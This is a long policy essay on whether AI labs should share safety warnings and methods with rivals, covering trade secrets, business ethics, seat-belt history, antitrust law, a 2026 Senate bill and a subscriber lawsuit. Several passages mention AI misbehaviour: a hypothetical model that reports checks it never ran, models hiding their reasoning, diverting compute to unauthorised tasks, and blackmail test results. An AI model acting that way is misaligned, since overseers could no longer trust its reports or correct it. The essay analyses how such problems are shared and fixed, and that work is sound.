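Sharing the method could do the most to speed the race, either through risk compensation or by improving a rival's product. But a lab that uses a fix itself can't easily justify withholding it on the grounds that others would use it to go faster, because the lab faces the same temptation and would have to explain why it alone can resist. It would do better to share the method with a rival that agrees to keep a limit on the risk it will accept, since a firm limit prevents the rise from 10% to 12.5%.

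Labs' own rules already allow a form of risk compensation, because better safeguards let a lab release more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Without those safeguards, its policy would have barred the release. Whether the public ends up safer depends on how strictly a lab enforces its limits, and labs can loosen them. OpenAI, for example, has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system.

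In the clearest reaction to a warning so far, Anthropic responded cautiously, halting its cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026. That is one case, and the news was public and embarrassing enough that a careless response would have been damaging. There is less evidence on how labs respond to shared safety methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well the safety measures common to leading developers work over the long term. No lab is known to have published figures on whether it shortened its testing or released a more capable model after adopting a rival's safeguard. Labs have records that could answer this, including release dates, testing times and estimates of the remaining risk before and after each new safeguard.

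## Safety methods as private property and selling points

A lab that refuses to share a safety method can argue that it paid for the method and owns it, as a drug company owns a drug. This argument doesn't depend on whether sharing would speed up the race. If safety helps the lab win customers, giving the method away also means giving away part of what it sells.

### How a company owns a method

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years from filing, even if those others come up with it independently. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. Patents are poorly suited to AI training methods because American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas and a lab can rarely tell what a rival does inside its data centres.

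Labs rely mostly on trade secrets to protect their methods. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can last indefinitely, but the law protects it only against theft and breach of confidence, so a rival that works out the same method independently may use it.

Much of a lab's knowledge is unwritten, such as which training examples work best or how strict to make a filter, and staff take it with them when they leave. Fortune (2026) reported that of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A company can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they will still remember what they learned.

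A lab can lose trade secret protection if it discloses the secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential, so it has a legal reason to be careful about whom it tells. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets the company remove trade secrets and details of training methods from its public risk reports. Outside reviewers see much more, but Anthropic may withhold information from them too if sharing it would endanger its legal right to treat it as confidential. The company expects this to be uncommon. The reviewers also assess whether the public redactions are reasonable.

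A lab can share a secret method with a rival under a confidentiality agreement and still own it. So ownership determines who may use the method without permission, but not whether the lab ought to give others permission.

### What customers pay for

A safety differentiator is a safety advantage that a company keeps to itself or advertises to win customers. Businesses will pay more for a model that follows instructions and doesn't fake its test results. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes many of the company's methods for training better-behaved models as "economically valuable", though Anthropic also funds safety research with no obvious market.

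*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists other reasons why a lab's managers might hoard safety work. They may want to be ready for tighter regulation before competitors are, or to save a result until the public cares more about it. A lab might also hide a method that costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab's own models don't use it.

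One commenter on the post doubted that customers would pay for protection against catastrophe. A bank that buys a safer model gets fewer errors, but it bears only a tiny part of the harm if the model helps someone start a pandemic, so it has little more reason to pay for that protection than a company has to pay to cut its carbon emissions. The post's author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap, since a model's diversion of computing power to unauthorised tasks is both an expense and a warning sign.

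Both points seem right, but they affect the three imagined cases differently. Customers would pay for an agent that reports its checks honestly (case A). Few would choose a supplier because its safeguards against biological weapons were harder to break (case B), so a lab would lose little business by sharing a defence against the attack in that case.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that competition over safety could help everyone. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and adds that "the market agrees". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei said that when a company adopts a practice that appeals to customers, the public and job-seekers, its competitors copy it to keep up. He would count this as success even if a competitor then won, because what matters is that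 "everyone is copying everyone else's good practices".

The theory works only if the practice gives its inventor an advantage, because otherwise competitors would have no reason to copy it. But once they copy it, the advantage disappears, so a lab that cares about profit will want its good practices to be admired and hard to imitate.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from March 2025, Amodei called understanding what happens inside models "a public good that benefits everyone". Anthropic had published all its work in this field, called interpretability, and the work had no commercial value for about four years. A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", and told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more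 in it themselves. A company can publish the science and sell products built on it without contradiction. But rivals that respond by investing more will repeat some of the work that went into those products, and their users will wait longer for the benefit.

The theory has a mixed record. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its scaling policy, it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies had built filters like its own against biological weapons. But the capability thresholds had not produced the hoped-for consensus about risk, and Anthropic now thinks that no company may be able to meet the strictest safeguards alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Meta took 17 months to publish a framework. He argues that competition puts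 some pressure on everybody but doesn't ensure that the last company adopts safe enough practices.

Competitors copied the safety measures they could see. Safety frameworks are public documents, and Anthropic had published a paper on its filters in early 2025. Competitors cannot copy a change to a training reward that nobody outside the company has heard of. The race to the top therefore depends on labs disclosing their methods, but a lab that uses safety as a selling point has a reason to withhold them.

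### The case for keeping a method

Suppose a lab spends $30 million on a safety method that brings in an extra $6 million a month for as long as no competitor has it, and competitors would need 18 months to develop it themselves. If the lab keeps the method secret, it earns $108 million, for a profit of $78 million. If it had to publish immediately, it would lose the $30 million, minus whatever the method was worth in preventing failures of its own models. A lab that expected such a rule might not do the research.

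Free-riding makes this worse, as the three-lab game showed, and a legal duty to publish might not solve it. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that labs could respond by doing less safety work or relabelling it as capability research. Secrecy might even have a benefit, since less careful labs would have to build their own safety teams. Those teams would understand the methods better, and funding them would leave less money for the race.

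A lab that hired the researchers and paid for the computing power can also reasonably object that it is unfair for a competitor that spent nothing to get the same result. Shareholders can add Friedman's objection to managers being generous with other people's money.

These arguments support rewarding a lab for its safety methods, but not giving it a right to refuse to share them. A fee could compensate the company and its shareholders without leaving other labs' users in danger. The incentive argument also depends on how much safety research labs would do without a reward. Anthropic's early interpretability work shows that a lab will sometimes fund research it gives away, but Anthropic describes safety as its mission, and other labs may need the prospect of profit.

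Shareholders don't always gain from secrecy either. General Motors recalled about 2.5 million cars in 2014, roughly a decade after it learned that a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. It accepted claims for 124 deaths, paid $625 million in compensation and forfeited $900 million to the US government. The company had hidden a defect in its own cars, so the case is weak evidence about sharing methods, but it should warn labs that hiding a flaw can hurt their investors.

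### Profits that a company should not make

The philosopher Joseph Heath developed an approach to business ethics that accepts the pursuit of profit but limits it. According to Rauterberg's (2016) review of his work, Heath endorses much of the view that managers should serve shareholders but objects to how people usually apply it.

Endörfer and Larue (2022) explain in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?* that, under ideal conditions, competition for profit leads to a Pareto-efficient result, in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Heath thinks this justifies the tough behaviour that markets allow. The justification fails when buyers can't judge quality, or when a transaction harms people outside it, as when a factory pollutes its neighbours' air. Heath sums up a manager's duty in such conditions as "Do not exploit market failures".

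Frontier AI has both problems. Customers can't inspect a model for hidden deception, and bystanders who would suffer from a biological attack never chose a supplier. By Heath's standard, a lab may win customers with a safer model, because it is then competing on quality. But if it knew that a rival's model had a dangerous flaw, said nothing, and waited to pick up the rival's customers after an accident, it would be profiting from their ignorance.

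Heath's rule seems to forbid a lab from hiding the warning but allow it to charge for the method, unless the price is so high that rivals' users stay at risk. Free-riding leads to underinvestment in safety research, which is also a market failure, and trade secrets and patents are meant to correct it. A lab can't dismiss the rule as hostile to business, because Heath derives his rules from what markets need to work well, without relying on rights or fairness, as a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* notes.

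Endörfer and Larue think Heath's approach is too demanding, because real markets fail everywhere and no manager can work out what a perfect market would have produced. If managers need only make deals that benefit both sides, the approach is too weak, since such deals can badly hurt third parties. They propose a narrower rule against exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. This rule is easier to apply, and it bears directly on safety-critical findings, because a lab that has measured a flaw in its own model can foresee the harm a similar model could cause.

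### Seat belts and crash data

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo Cars states that it immediately made Bohlin's patent available to all car makers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places that decision around 1963, when every Volvo came with front belts. If the later date is right, Volvo had exclusive use of the belt for a few years before sharing it.

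Opening Volvo's patent was not enough to put belts in every car, and their adoption also depended heavily on evidence and law. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), traces the history of safety belt patents back to 1903. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. The study helped persuade the United States to require belts in front seats. Volvo kept its reputation for safety even though competitors could use its best-known invention.

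Volvo gave away a simple seat belt design that didn't make competitors' cars faster. An AI lab may give up more by sharing a safety method, because the method could make a rival's model more useful. But the case for sharing is also stronger for AI, because people at risk from it often can't protect themselves, whereas Volvo's customers could see a belt and decide to wear it.

Self-driving car companies have been less generous. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, found that staff regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold", and another described rival cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area repeatedly collecting the same data. Companies also worried that the way they labelled crash data would reveal how their models worked. These firms can't sell their product until they show that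 it is safe, so few industries have a stronger commercial incentive to improve safety. Competition on safety can evidently lead companies to hoard what they learn as well as to make safer products.

### How open the labs are

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). The company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing its own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The work on OpenAI's models is more relevant here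 because people using those models could have benefited from the findings. But the embargo covered commercially important research in general, and the reports don't say how much of it concerned safety.

Fortune later linked the rules to DeepMind's trouble keeping staff, citing researchers at Zeki, the firm that analysed the departures. If they are right, labs that keep their findings secret lose some of the researchers who produce them.

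The evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic comes mostly from individuals' online posts and accounts collected in *On closed-door AI safety research*. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said in reply to a related question that most of its research on existential risk was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing practical work on problems such as prompt injection and biological weapons. Adler recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and a former policy researcher found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. In late 2023, an Anthropic researcher described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, but added that not everything was published. *On closed-door AI safety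 research* interprets the limits as dual-use risks and commercial costs. A second Anthropic researcher, asked more recently, said that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

Labs have innocent reasons for leaving work unpublished. Researchers are short of time, and small engineering improvements don't make impressive papers. Some also worry that models will imitate misbehaviour described in their training data. Publishing can also bring bad press, and one commenter recalled the hostile news coverage of Claude after Anthropic published its blackmail results. The post's author was confident that labs keep some safety research private but much less sure why, and nobody seems to have measured how much they keep private.

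The labs have also shared a good deal of their safety work. In 2025 OpenAI published a warning that penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning, and researchers from several companies then issued a joint warning. Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri and software for tracing how a model reaches an answer. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check content against a written policy, based on a tool it used internally. In 2026 Anthropic published the attack transcript and the account of its escape filter mentioned earlier, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchanged jailbreaks privately.

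Apart from OpenAI's content checker, these releases mostly help other people find or understand problems. Labs are less willing to share the working filters that protect their own products. Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

### Three compromises

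A lab could share the warning and sell the method, license the method cheaply, or publish it after a delay. The table extends the earlier example, on the assumption that the lab has four rivals and that two people a month can be expected to die because those rivals lack the method.

| Choice | Lab's profit on the method | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it until rivals develop their own | $78 million | 36 |
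| Publish after six months | $6 million | 12 |
| License it at once for $9 million per rival | $6 million | 0 |
| Publish at once | −$30 million | 0 |

The cheap licence earns the lab as much as a six-month delay would and prevents 12 more deaths. Even a lab that wanted to earn as much as it would from keeping the method secret could charge each rival $27 million, which is less than the $30 million the rival would spend developing the method itself. So profit and safety often conflict less than they seem to, provided the labs can agree on a price.

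Selling is slower than licensing on standard terms, because the parties have to bargain. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. A confidentiality agreement helps, but each month of negotiation in the example leads to two deaths. Selling works best for something elaborate that the buyer can test before paying, such as a system that monitors thousands of agents. The lab should give the warning free, before discussing price, because otherwise it could profit from the rival's alarm.

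A delay lets the lab earn something without finding a buyer, but it puts the public at risk. In the example, the lab gains $6 million for every month it waits, or $3 million per death. At the earlier figure of $13 million per prevented death, waiting would be defensible only if the lack of the method caused fewer than about one death every two months. Labs release new models every few months, so during a six-month delay a rival could train and sell a whole generation without the fix.

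None of these restrictions makes sense in case A, where the model reports checks it never ran. A warning that names the faulty reward already reveals most of the fix, so the lab has little left to sell, and it spent little on the fix. The lab should tell its rivals immediately and for free, then publish.

In case B, the jailbreak class for biological weapons, the lab has no method to sell yet. If it later builds a filter that blocks the attack, a cheap licence under a confidentiality agreement would be a good way to share it. Every lab needs much the same protection, the filter may have been expensive to build, and the agreement would help keep its details from attackers. Publication should wait until the other labs have a defence, and the lab's commercial plans should not affect the date.

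Case C, the unexpected dangerous capability, fits none of the three neatly. The lab's rivals may want to build what it has found, and selling the news would spread it to whoever paid most. A delay is the closest match, lasting as long as defenders need. But silence serves both the lab's commercial interest and public safety, so outsiders can't tell from it why the lab is keeping the secret. Someone without a stake in the lab's profits should decide when the delay ends.

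## What antitrust law lets competing labs share

When a lab decides to warn its rivals about a safety problem, its own lawyers may advise against it. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids companies to make agreements that restrain competition, and lawyers get nervous when competitors exchange confidential information. But the law restricts safety warnings much less than most other things that rival labs might discuss.

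### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove an agreement, so a company that acts alone does not violate Section 1 even if its competitors then copy it. Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

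Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal per se, because courts have found that they almost never do any good. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, the court won't consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, usually by raising prices or by reducing output, quality or choice, and most plaintiffs fail at this step. The companies can reply that the agreement also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff has to show that the companies could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

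Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit collect three times their losses, and any one company in the conspiracy may have to pay the whole sum. Individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years, but the Justice Department reserves criminal charges for obvious cartels, so an engineer who emails a competitor about a jailbreak is in no realistic danger of prison.

### Why a warning differs from a price

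Companies that tell each other their future prices can raise them together without a formal agreement, so courts are suspicious of such exchanges. A lab that warns its rivals that a common training reward teaches models to lie reveals neither its future prices nor the release date of its next model. The warning helps the rivals sell better products, which competition is supposed to give customers.

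In 2000, the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge a plan for members of the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, to exchange information about cyberattacks. The institute had asked the department about the plan, which included rules that kept prices out of the discussion.

An agreement to delay products is much riskier under antitrust law than a warning about a safety problem. If several labs agree to hold back their next models for three months, customers have less to choose from, and a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. An engineer's warning to a rival lab, such as "our model does this, so check yours," becomes a proposed restraint if the engineer adds "let's both wait until March." Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, lists output restrictions, market allocation and information sharing as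 the main antitrust concerns about cooperation on AI safety. Warnings raise only the concern about information sharing, and in its mildest form.

Labs can also face antitrust liability for sharing too selectively. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, barred members from passing its news to outsiders and let them obstruct membership applications from their local competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act. Courts today would ask how much market power the group had and whether outsiders needed what it was withholding. A forum of leading labs that withheld warnings from a competitor to punish it could face the same complaint, so antitrust law gives labs another reason to share warnings unconditionally.

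| What competing labs do | Likely treatment under current US law |
|---|---|
| Send a warning or evidence of a flaw | Rule of reason; very probably lawful |
| Share or license a fix | Rule of reason; usually lawful, unless they also agree not to develop better ones |
| Exchange future prices or release plans | Suspicious, and possible evidence of a cartel |
| Agree to delay models | Possibly illegal per se |
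| Jointly refuse to warn a competitor | Depends on the group's power and its reasons |

### Carmakers and engineers

In a famous American case about sharing safety technology, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in 1969 over smog. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to pool their research on pollution controls and license the resulting patents to each other without royalties. They presented this as cooperation in the public interest, but the government alleged that they had agreed not to compete. Because every company would get each invention at the same time, none could gain by being first. The government also alleged that they had agreed on dates before which nobody would install new equipment, and that in 1964 they agreed to try to delay new exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. After California approved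 devices from companies outside the car industry, which triggered a legal requirement, the carmakers installed controls on their 1966 models.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the pooling was illegal by itself. But the settlement barred them from exchanging confidential information about their applied research on pollution controls, which is close to what a lab does when it shares a safety method. A lab that sends rivals a fix should therefore avoid the features that made the carmakers' arrangement harmful. It should not promise to wait for the others before using a fix, or agree that nobody will go beyond the common standard. The case also gives some legal support to the idea of a race to the top, since the government was protecting each carmaker's incentive to be the first with a cleaner car.

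The code of ethics at issue in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners, and that people would die in badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not escape that decision by arguing that competition in its own field was dangerous.

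The engineers' argument is nearly the same as the one for an agreed slowdown in AI, which is that racing makes labs careless and carelessness could kill people. Labs would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition. Customers can't inspect a model for hidden flaws, so a common testing standard might give them the confidence to buy, a benefit courts can count. That could justify agreed tests, but a general pause would be much harder to justify. The ruling doesn't stop a lab from simply warning its rivals, because companies need a justification only if the plaintiff has shown harm to competition, and a warning doesn't restrain anyone.

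European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust, and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for this. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation, such as agreeing common quality standards for the cleaning fluid, raised no concern.

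### Guidance that came and went

Although the law seems favourable to warnings, labs are cautious about sharing them because lawyers can seldom promise that an exchange is safe. The rule of reason depends on the facts of each case, and lawyers have lost some of the official guidance they used to rely on.

Cybersecurity had a similar problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, found that companies were hesitating to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies said that antitrust should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", reasoning that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information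 Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted these exchanges from antitrust law.

The 2015 law protects exchanges about threats to computer systems. It probably covers the stolen credentials and software flaws that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that it also covers jailbreaks, because it includes methods of defeating a security control. But a model that lies about its work doesn't obviously threaten any computer system, and the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) argues that no comparable law protects developers who coordinate against risks specific to AI. A stopgap keeps the 2015 law in force only until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

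The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000, were the agencies' general advice to competitors who work together. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 as out of date and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next month, voted against the withdrawal. Labs lost less than they sometimes imply, because the guidelines' main safe harbour covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum surely hold more than that. But the guidelines did explain how the agencies would analyse an exchange of information, and a cautious lawyer could cite that explanation.

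In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, asked them to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. RAND and several other organisations also asked for guidance on AI. An article in Lawfare more modestly proposes that the agencies announce they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. The agencies had not issued any guidance on AI when the Just Security article appeared, after a bill was introduced in July.

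The best evidence of how doubt affects the labs is the testimony of Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect adversarial distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security says that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers when they speak off the record. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicting that company lawyers would not let ordinary researchers talk freely to their counterparts at other labs.

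Most of these witnesses want the law changed, so they have a reason to stress its effects. Yet the same companies have exchanged jailbreaks through the Forum, and two of them tested each other's models in 2025. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage the labs from cooperating. Meserole's testimony also concerns joint action against outsiders who copy models. This is legally harder than sending a warning, because a shared blacklist of customers could look like a boycott.

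### The bill of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to remove the doubt, with sponsors from both parties in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that work together against six kinds of danger:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
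- AI that substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, including by deception
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weaknesses that let intruders into a model and so create such a risk, or that serve one of the four countries

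Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about any of these risks without telling the government, provided they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The definition allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of the action. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only after giving the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would stay confidential.

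Anyone who relied on the exemption in court would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Even if companies qualified for the exemption, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase AI security risks overall.

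All three hypothetical findings would probably qualify. The jailbreak class for biological weapons (case B) clearly concerns the second risk on the list, as does an unexpected ability to attack computer networks (case C). The model that reports checks it never ran (case A) fits the fourth, because its deception makes it harder for people to oversee its work. A lab would still have to show that the reduction was substantial.

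The exclusive-purpose requirement is easier to meet for warnings than for methods. The fix in case A makes a model more honest but also easier to sell, so a plaintiff could argue that the commercial benefit was more than insubstantial, or that the recipient had used the information to improve its product. A lab that charged rivals for a filter would have the same problem. Ordinary law already allows most licences, so these labs might do without the exemption, but the bill would still give the least certainty to the exchanges with the highest commercial stakes.

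The 2015 law's exemption doesn't cover exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning", but the 2026 bill leaves both out of its exclusions. The omission makes sense, because labs need to compare accounts to trace distillation and discuss release plans to agree on a delay. It also means that the bill would allow conversations that antitrust lawyers normally stop, which explains some of the opposition to it.

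No lab can rely on the bill yet. Schiff and Banks filed an earlier version on July 13 as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, but it did not get a vote (Congressional Record, 2026). That version protected only exchanges of information and assistance about a delay, while the July 23 bill would also protect the agreement to delay. Representative Bob Latta offered similar language in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The two chambers were still reconciling their versions on October 6, and the House version would extend the 2015 law to 2035 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National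 Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December, and it was still unconfirmed whether the bill would include the AI exemption.

### Who wants an exemption

When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because labs can agree on tests and exchange warnings under current law, while a waiver would matter most for agreements about the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies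 want protection from smaller competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in San Francisco, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim the companies agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. As evidence, they cite Amodei's essay, the other leaders' public agreement with it on the same day, and a July statement in which senior staff at several labs mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. *The AI slowdown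 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint needs more than parallel conduct to suggest one. Four executives publicly praising the same idea is some evidence, but they could have done that without committing to anything. The plaintiffs don't object to warnings, to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. But the case gives lawyers a reason to watch what engineers write to competitors. If a message about a jailbreak also mentions holding back a release, a plaintiff could use it to show that the companies were coordinating.

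In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a statutory exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition, and preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. A third thought that a standard-setting body, similar to the Standards Authority the labs are planning, could work within existing law. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so the answers are only weak evidence about warnings, which are easier to defend.

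The Just Security article, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors on it, replies that guidance binds neither private plaintiffs nor state governments. Even if the agencies had published excellent guidance in August, the four subscribers could still have sued in September. An exemption would help the labs more in court, but they would have to prove their good faith, so a plaintiff might still reach discovery and demand their emails.

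Quick guidance would probably be enough to get labs sharing warnings, since the law already favours them and the main obstacle is their lawyers' doubt. An agreed slowdown would need more than guidance. If *Professional Engineers* rules out the safety defence, only Congress can create one, and the sceptics are right to demand strict conditions for it. A US exemption would not protect the labs in Europe, where the European Commission would apply Article 101 to any agreement that affected European customers.

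### When legal risk excuses silence

In a statement published by Rep. Whitesides's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed the bill because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", though antitrust law already gives them little excuse to withhold most warnings.

A lab should weigh legal risk like any other cost. Suppose the finder and a rival lab together have ten million customers who each pay $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year in total. If a court found that an agreement between the labs had made the subscriptions worth 5% less, the loss would be $120 million and the trebled damages $360 million. An agreement to delay might have a one in ten chance of that outcome, so its expected cost would be $36 million. For a purely technical warning, one in 10,000 seems a high estimate, and the expected cost would be $36,000. The hypothetical briefing described earlier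 cost $50,000 and prevented five deaths in expectation. The legal risk raises the total to $86,000, or about $17,000 per expected life saved. Lawyers' fees would add to this, but not nearly enough to make the rescue hard.

So lawyers' worries alone don't excuse a lab from sharing a warning. The lab has to ask them about the specific warning it wants to send, with prices and release plans left out, because advice against a joint slowdown doesn't cover such a warning. If they still object, the lab should look for a way to share the finding that meets the objection. Publication is usually the easiest, since a lab that publishes a finding by itself has made no agreement. In case A, where a leak would hurt hardly anyone, a lab that is afraid to email its rivals should publish the warning and the fix.

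In case B, the lab can't publish its warning, because that would help attackers. It could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, as Just Security points out, and a warning about a jailbreak for biological weapons can't wait that long. Since a lab can foresee that it will one day have such a warning to send, it should seek clearance now for a permanent channel with fixed rules on what staff may discuss, as the electricity companies did in 2000. If it doesn't, it can't later use the delay as an excuse for failing to warn its rivals.

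If the emergency comes first, the lab should send the warning anyway, keep it technical, and copy the Justice Department at the same time. The copy creates no immunity, but a company that reports its own conversation is unlikely to look like part of a secret cartel. A small startup has more reason to worry, because it may have no antitrust lawyer and could not survive a large judgment. It can reasonably give the finding to a government agency and ask it to pass the finding on, provided the startup checks that the agency has done so.

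A lab may, however, face a serious legal risk if it agrees with its rivals to keep every model with a certain ability off the market. Even a lab that believes in such a delay can reasonably refuse to agree to it without a waiver. It can still hold back its own model, tell its rivals what it found, and ask the government to make the others wait. Competitors can lawfully ask for regulation together, as the *Buist* plaintiffs also accept. A lab that cites antitrust law as its reason for silence should also tell the agencies how many warnings it has withheld and what kind they were, so that the agencies know which conversations their guidance has to cover.

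## How nuclear and chemical companies came to share hazard information

Antitrust law and rivalry had little to do with the nuclear industry's best-known failure to pass on a warning, which began with an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open on the plant's pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the tank rose. The operators apparently took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they turned off the emergency cooling. They closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, and the plant, which had been running at only 9% of full power, was not seriously damaged.

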